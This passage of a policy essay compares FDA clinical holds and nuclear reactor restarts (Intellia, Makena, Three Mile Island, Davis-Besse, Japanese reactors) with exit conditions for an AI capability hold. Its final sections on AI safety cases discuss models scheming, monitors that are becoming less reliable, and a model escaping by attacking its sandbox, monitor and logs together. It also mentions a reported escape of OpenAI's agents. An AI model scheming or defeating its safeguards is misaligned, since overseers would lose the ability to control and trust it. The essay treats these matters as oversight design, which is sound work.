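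The director of the review division, a fairly senior official but not a political appointee, decides whether to impose or lift the hold and may not delegate that decision further down. Reviewers make a recommendation. If their team leader disagrees, the leader must explain why in a separate memo, so the dispute stays on record even if the director ignores it.

To end the hold, the company submits a *complete response*. Under the manual, a response is complete if it answers every point in the letter, even if some of the answers turn out to be inadequate. Staff have 14 days to tell the company that something is missing. If nothing is missing, the agency must reply within 30 days of receiving the response and give its reasons. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) announced the rule change that introduced the 30-day deadline.

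The regulation gives the FDA 30 days to answer the company, but if the agency misses that deadline, the company must still wait until the FDA tells it that the hold is over. This prevents an administrative lapse from allowing a dangerous trial to resume. A rule for AI holds could use almost the same wording.

The FDA can respond by lifting the hold, continuing it or replacing it with a *partial hold*, which lets some trials, or some parts of a trial, go ahead while others stay stopped. It may also continue a hold because of a problem it first noticed in the company's response. That is sensible when new data reveal a new danger, but it means the FDA can add to the conditions for lifting a hold. A company that objects can ask for reconsideration. If every trial of a drug stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may move to terminate the application after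 five inactive years. Some holds therefore end without anyone determining whether the drug was safe.

### One hold, released in two stages

On 24 October 2025, Intellia Therapeutics received a report that a patient given its experimental treatment, nex-z, had severe liver abnormalities. Nex-z is a single infusion that edits a gene inside the body. It is meant to treat transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which deposits of a faulty protein damage the heart or the nerves. Intellia was running two late-stage trials, MAGNITUDE for the heart form and MAGNITUDE-2 for the nerve form. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reports that more than 650 people had enrolled in MAGNITUDE and 47 in MAGNITUDE-2, and that about 450 of them had received nex-z.

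The trial plan had already set criteria for a pause, and the results met them. Intellia (2025) announced on 27 October that it had stopped dosing in both trials. The FDA imposed its holds two days later, and the patient died soon afterwards.

The FDA lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 first. On 27 January, 90 days after the hold began, Intellia (2026) announced that the trial could resume with closer monitoring of patients' livers. RARE Daily's *FDA Lifts Hold on Intellia's Experimental Gene-Editing Therapy for ATTR-CM* (2026) reports that MAGNITUDE, in which the injury had happened, stayed on hold until early March, when the FDA and the company agreed on safety measures for it too. Restarting the smaller trial first meant that far fewer people would be at risk if the new precautions failed.

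Intellia did not have to prove that nex-z was harmless. Its chief executive said the patient had died of sepsis after surgeons found an ulcer and a perforation in the abdomen, and Clinical Trials Arena's *Intellia Therapeutics to resume dosing of gene therapy in Phase III trial* reported that the company believed liver failure was not the cause. The published conditions concerned how doctors would catch and manage the next liver injury. Accepting this was reasonable because blood tests can reveal liver damage while there is still time to treat it.

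Regulators can lift a hold on testing a drug and later impose another if new safety concerns arise. In August 2026 the FDA halted testing of a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, for the second time that year. Investigators had found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).

### Overruling the experts

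The FDA's treatment of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, shows the risk of changing exit conditions late. In 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of the same design because they looked likely to fail. When it analysed the fuller data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other did not.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition go on sale based on its effect on a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The stand-in was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds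 up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

An agency legally responsible for a decision should be able to disagree with its advisers. This case is troubling because the committee voted on whether the drug helped patients, and the agency then approved it for clearing plaque without asking the committee to vote on that basis for approval. Officials who wanted to end an AI hold could similarly ask experts whether a model is safe, be told it is not, and then certify that it has passed a benchmark they consider a good predictor of safety.

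A second public body limited aducanumab's use. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, largely refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

### The burden after approval

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 after a trial of about 460 women, on the condition that the company run another trial to confirm the benefit. That trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. The rate of birth before 35 weeks was 11.0% with the drug and 11.5% with a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

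The company would have had no case if it had brought those results to the FDA with a new application. But Makena was already on sale, and it stayed on sale during the dispute. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022 (MDedge, *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*). An advisory committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The approval ended on 6 April 2023, after a process that took nearly three years, according to JD Supra. Fortune (2023) reported that the manufacturer had repeatedly tried to keep the drug on the market while it ran more studies.

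Doubt about Makena would have kept it off the market in 2010, but because the drug had since been approved, doubt a decade later kept it on the market. Congress responded in December 2022 by simplifying the withdrawal procedure and letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Provisional permission for an AI system could go further and expire on a set date unless the developer supplies the promised evidence. The developer would then have a reason to finish the work quickly, and officials would not have to win a case to remove a product that already has paying customers.

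### How many bad drugs should a regulator approve?

In a conventional trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Regulators apply the same limit to headache pills and cancer drugs, which is odd because wrongly rejecting a drug does far more harm when patients are dying.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what the limit should be for different diseases. A false approval exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while a false refusal leaves them with a disease that the drug would have treated. The economists use US data on death and disability to weigh these harms against each other, and then find the trial design that minimizes total expected harm.

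The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, to avoid missing a drug that works. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of the people who have it, the best limit is a little over 1%, stricter than the usual standard.

A made-up example shows why the number can be so high. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials that would detect an effective drug 80% of the time at the usual 2.5% limit. The regulator would approve about 13 useless drugs and reject 100 effective ones. If it raised the limit to 28% without changing the size of the trials, it would approve 140 useless drugs but reject only about 7 effective ones. It would therefore approve about 127 more useless drugs and 93 more effective ones. The change would be worthwhile if rejecting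 an effective drug did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is surely true for pancreatic cancer.

The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it treats the supply of drugs as fixed. The work of Bates and colleagues suggests that a limit of 28% would attract companies with products they did not believe in, which would raise the share of useless drugs. The method is still a good argument against using one standard of proof for every decision. The FDA has not moved far towards it. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the agency's January draft about a more flexible kind of statistics, notes that the draft's first approach is still to calibrate a trial to its false-positive rate.

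Critics began accusing the agency of excessive caution soon after the 1962 amendments. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful medicines had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the *drug lag*. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after 1962 and argued that the lost benefits outweighed the protection. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and that many of the missing drugs would have been little use.

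*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, argues that officials who fear blame will refuse drugs too often, because newspapers report the deaths caused by a bad drug, while people who die for want of a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

This is persuasive about drugs, but I would not assume that it describes AI.

The companies that a capability hold would stop are rich, well connected and vocal, and they would make sure everyone heard about the drawbacks of delay. An official who ended the hold too early might face no complaints until it was too late.

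Much of the drug lag also had little to do with the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Typical review times fell from more than two years in the late 1980s to about one, though the law still required substantial evidence. An understaffed office could likewise make an AI hold last too long, and hiring assessors would be a safer remedy than weakening the exit conditions. The drawback of the fees is that the agency now depends on the industry for much of its budget.

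### From two trials to one

For most of the period since 1962, the FDA generally read "substantial evidence" as two successful trials. A 1997 law said one trial plus confirmatory evidence could also be enough. In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that this would become the normal requirement (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The confirmatory evidence can come from animal studies, related drugs or knowledge of how the drug works.

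They acknowledge that requiring a second trial cuts the number of ineffective drugs that pass by luck from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But they argue that companies now understand the biology of their drugs too well to be testing inert substances, and that two badly designed trials are worth less than one good one. The FDA can still ask for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague.

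The change also affects which drugs are worth submitting. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a major trial at $30 million to $150 million. At $100 million per trial, and ignoring the confirmatory evidence, a company with a useless drug could expect to profit from running a single trial if approval were worth more than $4 billion. With two trials run side by side, approval would have to be worth more than $300 billion. Confirmatory evidence will screen out some of these drugs, but Makena and aducanumab suggest it will miss others. Makena won approval after one encouraging trial, and a larger trial found no benefit. Aducanumab cleared plaque as intended, but only one of Biogen's two trials succeeded. If Biogen had run only that one, there would have been no failed trial to count against the drug.

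In practice, the standard had been weakening for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA set out the one-trial route in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in June that it has not yet finalized.

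The phrase "substantial evidence" has remained in place throughout these changes. Congress allowed a looser reading of it in 1997, but officials decided how often to use that reading. An exit condition such as "broad scientific consensus" would leave even more room for interpretation, and rivalry with other countries could push officials toward a lenient one. Drug regulators already face that pressure. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* describes an article in which the acting head of the biologics centre argues that the United States is losing early trials to China and that its process for permitting them is outdated.

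### What an AI hold could borrow

Most of the clinical hold would transfer easily to AI. Regulators could stop work because a developer had given them too little information, and state the conditions for lifting the hold in a letter. They could answer the developer's complete response within a fixed time, with the hold in force until they did. A partial hold could allow safety research on an existing model but not the training of a stronger one. Developers could also write down in advance which test results would make them pause, as Intellia did, to avoid arguing about the threshold during an emergency.

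The comparison between drugs and AI is much weaker when it comes to how much harm a mistake can do. A phase 1 trial puts a few dozen people at risk. A drug on the market can harm only the people who take it, or their children, and doctors can stop prescribing it. The FDA can therefore accept a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, because it will have later opportunities to correct the error. An escaped AI system could harm people who had never used it, and officials might have no opportunity to correct the mistake. Testing may itself be the dangerous step, as the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

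A patient dying of pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug risks a life that the disease would soon end anyway. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery relies on similar reasoning, but resuming AI development would risk the lives of everyone, including healthy people.

Drug regulators also have better evidence. They can assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, so that any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug, and they can order a repeat of the trial if the result looks doubtful. AI developers can do some of this by running the same model thousands of times, varying the conditions at random and counting how often it cheats. But they cannot safely give a model a real chance to seize power and see what it does, and they have no second world to use as a control group. A model, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is being tested.

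Evidence about one AI model may not apply to its successor. The FDA is starting to let makers of gene therapies reuse earlier findings. In October, Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* on a framework for approving therapies that treat different groups of patients with the same disease. Reusing findings can work when a company changes a small, known part of a treatment and leaves the rest alone. But a new frontier model usually differs from the last one in ways its developers discover only after training it.

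## How are nuclear reactors licensed, and how are they restarted after a shutdown?

Nuclear regulators judge most of a reactor's danger in advance, from calculations, tests of individual parts and the record of similar plants. They can't measure how often reactors melt down by running a trial, the way a drug regulator can learn what a drug does by giving it to a few hundred people. Officials deciding whether to end a hold on AI capability would be in much the same position. The part of nuclear regulators' work that most resembles ending a hold is deciding whether to restart finished reactors that they have kept shut for years.

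### How a US reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear reactors in the US. It has up to five commissioners, who are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs it. A newer route combines the two.

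The company first writes a safety analysis that describes the site and the design, lists the accidents the plant must withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe, and calculates what would happen in each. NRC engineers check the analysis, repeat some of the calculations and send the company questions, often hundreds. They then publish their own safety evaluation. The company pays for the hours they spend on the review.

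The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, also reviews the safety case for new designs. In 1956 the committee reported that there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could run there without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports public, so people can now see when the commissioners overrule it.

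Trade unions challenged the Fermi 1 permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, ruling that the commission could leave some safety questions open until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the momentum would be on its side. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped. Douglas's point applies more strongly to a developer that has spent billions on a training run and wants permission to use the result.

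The law requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Neighbours, states and campaign groups can also demand a contested hearing. They have to file *contentions*, which are specific claims, backed by facts, that something is wrong with the application. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to admit and then rules on them. The commissioners vote on whether to issue the permit.

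### What "safe enough" means

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licensed reactor to give the public "adequate protection", but Congress never defined the phrase. The NRC presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it asks for anything beyond that.

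Before issuing an operating licence, the NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that running the plant will not endanger the public. A court held in 1976 that this standard requires less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the commissioners have refused to equate it with 95% confidence or any other percentage.

Adequate protection is therefore a limit on risk, while reasonable assurance is a standard of proof. Exit conditions for an AI hold would need both. But the NRC's phrases get their meaning from thousands of pages of regulations, on everything from pipe welds to control-room staffing. An AI regulator has no such regulations, so copying the phrases would not achieve much.

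### The burden before and after a licence

Under the NRC's *Burden of proof* rule, "the applicant or the proponent of an order", which in a licensing hearing is the company, has to prove its case unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. Objectors need enough evidence to get a contention admitted, but they don't have to prove that the reactor is dangerous. A narrower rule for disputes about storing spent fuel, the NRC's *Burden of proof* (2010), gives the applicant the "risk of non-persuasion", so the company loses if the board is undecided.

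Once a company has its licence, NRC staff who want to suspend it or impose new conditions on it must prove their case, as the proponent of the order. They can make an urgent order take effect immediately only if they have adequate evidence, not just suspicion. If the NRC wants a licensed plant to have better equipment than adequate protection requires, it generally has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and would be worth the cost.

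A reactor licence therefore protects its owner when doubts arise, much as FDA approval protected Makena. An AI developer with an open-ended licence to train models above the ceiling would have the same protection, even though each new model might pose dangers that nobody had considered when officials issued the licence.

### Britain's safety cases

American nuclear companies mostly have to show that they comply with detailed rules. In Britain, the operator writes a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for weaknesses in it. The operator has to argue that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it must take any further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If prosecutors accuse an operator of doing too little, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

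British inspectors also have numerical targets. They want the risk of an accident at a site killing 100 or more people to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Unlike the example ceilings from Wasil and colleagues, these figures clearly apply to one site for one year.

The British approach suits new technology because an operator can make its case before anyone has written detailed rules. It also depends heavily on inspectors who know enough to find weak points in an argument that a well-paid team has spent years refining.

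British operators may need the regulator's consent to restart a reactor even after a routine shutdown for inspection. In 2018, inspections of a reactor at Hunterston B, in Scotland, revealed more cracks in its graphite core than its safety case permitted. Nobody can replace the graphite, so the operator, EDF, wrote a new case arguing that the reactor could shut down safely with many more cracks than the old limit allowed. The regulator accepted this argument in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation.

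EDF had met the limit by changing it, which can be legitimate when new tests show that the old limit was too cautious, as EDF argued here. But AI developers would have a strong incentive to try the same thing with weaker evidence. Limiting the permission to six months was a sensible precaution because EDF had to inspect the core again before asking for more time.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On 28 March 1979, about half of the core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 1, next door, was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. In July the NRC ordered the operator, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut. The commissioners said they lacked reasonable assurance that the company could run Unit 1 safely, though they had not found that the reactor was dangerous. The order in effect put a company that already had a licence back in the position of an applicant.

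A second order, in August, listed improvements for the company to make and required a licensing board to hold hearings on whether they were enough. The board heard evidence about the equipment, the emergency plans, the separation of Unit 1 from the wrecked Unit 2, and the competence of the managers.

The managers and operators caused the most trouble. In 1981, the board learned that operators had cheated on their licensing exams, and it reopened the hearings. In 1984, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests done at Unit 2 before the accident and did not contest six other charges. Both the hearings and the long repair of corroded steam generators at Unit 1 delayed the restart.

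In May 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1 by about two to one, but the referendum was not binding. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued in court that environmental law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the psychological harm a restart would do to people living nearby. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 1983. Residents could contest the evidence, but their opposition had no formal weight. The Statement on Superintelligence would instead make public support a condition for ending a hold, a condition the Unit 1 restart would probably not have met in 1982.

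The commissioners voted 4 to 1 for a restart in May 1985. The dissenter, James Asselstine, thought the NRC had left questions about the company's integrity unresolved. Opponents sued, and a federal appeals court blocked the restart while it considered the case, then ruled for the NRC. On 2 October the Supreme Court refused to extend the block. The reactor started the next day, six and a half years after the accident, and ran until 2019.

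This case is some evidence that a hold can end even when ending it is unpopular. It also suggests that the conditions for ending a hold on AI should cover the developer as well as the model, because evidence from a company that has falsified records is much less reliable.

### Davis-Besse

In autumn 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, because inspectors had found such cracks at similar plants. The staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. When workers examined its steel lid in March 2002, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in it about the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held in the coolant.

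The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had influenced the delay. He also found that the agency seemed to have adopted an informal rule requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. A lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. Officials had moved the burden of proof from the company to themselves without any change in the law. AI regulators could easily do the same, especially if the company stood to lose billions.

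FirstEnergy agreed not to restart Davis-Besse without the NRC's approval. The NRC appointed an oversight panel, which published a restart checklist in August 2002. FirstEnergy had to find out what had caused the damage and why its staff had missed it, repair or replace the equipment, fix its inspection programmes, and show that its managers and workers now took safety seriously. The panel closed an item only after NRC inspectors had checked the company's work, and it discussed progress at regular public meetings near the plant.

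The panel added to its checklist during the shutdown. For example, it added some of the emergency pumps after engineers discovered that debris could wreck them during an accident. The list was public, so each addition was visible, though adding conditions halfway through may seem unfair. In December 2003, when FirstEnergy thought it was nearly ready, inspectors watched the operators at work and found that they weren't ready. The NRC's regional administrator approved the restart in March 2004, on the panel's recommendation, and required outside assessments of the plant every year for five years.

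Davis-Besse reopened in about two years, while Three Mile Island took six and a half, partly because Davis-Besse had no long contested hearing. Without one, outsiders could comment but had much less power to challenge the evidence. A checklist also works best for known faults, so it would suit a developer that had to fix a broken sandbox or a missing monitor better than one that had to show a new model had no dangerous behaviors.

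### Japan's three hurdles

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body with five commissioners. In 2013 the authority introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power. The standards also applied to existing reactors, so owners had to apply again for plants that had been running for decades.

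Only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by June 2026, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026). Owners have decided to scrap many of the others.

After the authority gives its approval, a utility customarily seeks the consent of the host town and the prefectural governor. No law requires this, but utilities treat it as essential.

In a 1992 case about the Ikata plant, Japan's Supreme Court held that people who challenge a reactor's approval ordinarily have to prove that the regulator acted unreasonably. But because the regulator holds the evidence, it must first show that its decision had a reasonable basis. If it can't, the court will presume that the decision was unreasonable. This rule is a useful compromise for AI, where outsiders would have even less access to the evidence.

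In March 2016, a district court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric to shut down a reactor at Takahama that had restarted weeks earlier. Japan's nuclear regulator had approved the reactor, but the judges thought the company had not adequately explained why it was safe. A higher court lifted the injunction a year later. Each extra body with a veto makes it less likely that an unsafe reactor will be approved but more likely that a safe one will be refused, and judges without technical training may block more safe reactors than unsafe ones.

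Refusing to restart reactors that were safe did harm in Japan. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the Fukushima accident did. Their estimate concerns the immediate shutdown more than the slow restarts, and it cannot account for any accidents that the shutdown prevented.

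### Tsuruga 2

Japan's 2013 standards forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault. A fault counts as active if nobody can rule out that it has moved in roughly the past 120,000 to 130,000 years.

In 2015, Japan Atomic Power applied to restart its Tsuruga 2 reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Geologists had found a fault about 300 metres from the reactor building. The company argued that the fault was not active and did not continue under the reactor. During the review, officials discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents, and they suspended the review more than once.

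In November 2024 the authority refused the application, its first refusal under the new standards, because Japan Atomic Power had not ruled out either that the fault was active or that it ran beneath the building. The authority had not proved either possibility, so the same evidence would have let the reactor restart if the regulator had borne the burden of proof. The company said it would carry out more surveys and apply again.

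The rule is strict but workable because geologists know what evidence would settle the matter. They can dig a trench, date the layers of soil above a fault and see whether it has disturbed them. No one yet has an equally dependable method for detecting the hidden intentions that worried Barnett. Drafters who want to copy the Tsuruga rule should first check that some obtainable evidence could satisfy it.

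### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. The authority approved the safety design of two of its reactors in 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The ban lasted until the end of 2023.

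TEPCO then waited almost two more years for local consent. Campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal. In a 2025 prefectural survey, about 60% of residents thought the conditions for a restart were not in place. The governor consented anyway that November, the assembly backed him in December, and TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026. TEPCO had to stop the reactor within about a day because of an alarm, and tried again in February.

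In November, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). A data scandal and delays elsewhere have also slowed the Japanese government's nuclear plans (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*).

Drafters tend to write exit conditions about the last disaster, and this long list of conditions left out the storage of used fuel. Yamaguchi reports that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's cooling pools for used fuel will be full in five years, and Japan has no permanent place to put the waste.

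### The push for faster licences

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the revised rules must set fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on the continued operation of existing ones, and balance safety against the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already set a 25-month limit for some applications.

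A deadline can hide a switch to approval by default, as the 60-day rule did for drugs before 1962. The NRC has avoided this so far. Its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) interprets the order as requiring timely approval only if the agency's evaluation finds that the application meets the requirements, so an applicant cannot get a licence merely because officials are late.

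The agency has also changed the schedule for contested hearings, which used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review and often took years. Hearings will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, and most should end within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The standards that applicants must meet remain the same.

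Objectors will therefore have to start arguing before they see the staff's conclusions. They can raise new points when new information appears, but the March proposal set a closing date for the record. After that date, a new contention would have to concern a significant issue and be likely to affect the outcome. The company would still formally bear the burden of proof, but objectors would have to meet a stricter standard when they raise problems discovered late. That would be a bad rule for AI, because researchers often find a model's most worrying behaviour late.

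Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that the mandatory hearings, which used to confirm the staff's finished review, will now take place early in the process, when the NRC thinks public input is most useful. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on new designs and other important safety issues under a rule that the NRC announced in November (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Reserving scarce experts for unfamiliar problems makes sense if someone can reliably identify those problems.

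Another new rule lets companies support their applications with results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). An AI regulator could ask a developer that relies on tests of an earlier model to identify differences that could affect safety.

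The clearest effect of Executive Order 14300 so far is on the NRC's workload. By May 2026 the agency had 33 sets of rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that some might miss the 18-month deadline (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026)). The NRC also issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. C3 Newsmag's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* lists the permit among the milestones of the order's first year.

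It is too early to know whether faster reviews miss more faults, because no reactor has yet gone through the new process and run for long. In Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned of significant safety and reliability problems. Pressure on the NRC's commissioners is a subtler danger. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and others who fear losing their jobs may accept weaker evidence as meeting the reasonable assurance standard.

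### Reactors and AI models

Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a plant has a 3% chance each year of losing its outside power supply. Each of its two backup generators has a 2% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 20% chance that nobody will restore power before the core melts. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 1 in 400,000.

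If there is also a 1% chance that whatever cuts the outside power destroys both generators, that route alone has a yearly probability of 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 1 in 17,000, which is 25 times as high. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers already knew that a loss of all power could melt a core, but they had underestimated how large the tsunami could be.

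Even though the physics is well understood, reactors have melted down more often than regulators hoped. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, although three were at Fukushima and had the same cause.

AI developers are in a weaker position at almost every step of this calculation. They cannot list all the ways a more capable model might cause a catastrophe, and they have little data for estimating the probabilities. They also cannot assume that their safeguards will fail independently because, unlike a flood at a reactor, a model trying to escape could target its sandbox, monitor and activity logs all at once.

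A restarted reactor is the same machine as before, usually with years of operating records. Releasing an existing model after repairs would be fairly similar, so something like the Davis-Besse restart checklist could work well. Training a stronger model is closer to building a reactor of a new design. But the NRC can leave some safety questions open while a reactor is being built, because it cannot melt down until it has fuel. A model may become dangerous during training, so a regulator would have to settle the hardest questions before training began.

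## What evidence could show that AI development is safe to resume?

An AI regulator would have no detailed rulebook to check a developer's work against, so the developer would probably have to write its own safety case, as the operators of British reactors do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has researched them since 2024.

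### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model running on the company's own servers could not help a novice make a biological weapon. The writer breaks this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results. The writer must then show how the evidence supports the claim. If the model failed 200 virology questions, the writer must explain why a model that can't answer them could not help in some other way.

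The writer also lists the known objections, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. The writer must either answer each one or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for mostly writing theirs for finished models. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the case. A case that begins at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutinising it. This criticism applies even more to a capability hold than to a product launch, because the developer would need permission to resume before it had a finished model to test.

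### Unable, contained or trustworthy

The simplest argument is that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Developers have relied on it most because they can test whether a system lacks an ability. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. Because a hold exists to stop models that might be capable enough to be dangerous, a developer that wanted to train above the hold's capability ceiling could rarely use it.

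In a *control* argument, developers accept that the model might try to cause harm but claim that safeguards would stop it. These might include a second model that checks the first one's actions, limits on internet access, and staff who can shut the system down. Testers can instruct a model to misbehave and count how often the safeguards catch it. It is harder to estimate how much protection the safeguards provide together because, as with a reactor's backup generators, a single cause might defeat several at once. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, requires developers to have evidence before they assume that safeguards fail independently. Monitoring is also getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

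The remaining option is to argue that the model would not try to cause harm. A developer would eventually need this argument for any system able to defeat every safeguard, and it is the hardest to support. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, used a training method to cut scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but a model that schemed in 1% of its tasks would still scheme in 10,000 out of a million.

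### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, even if its goals were wrong.

DeepMind first claimed that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to recognize and use facts about what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, Gemini could not do severe harm by scheming.

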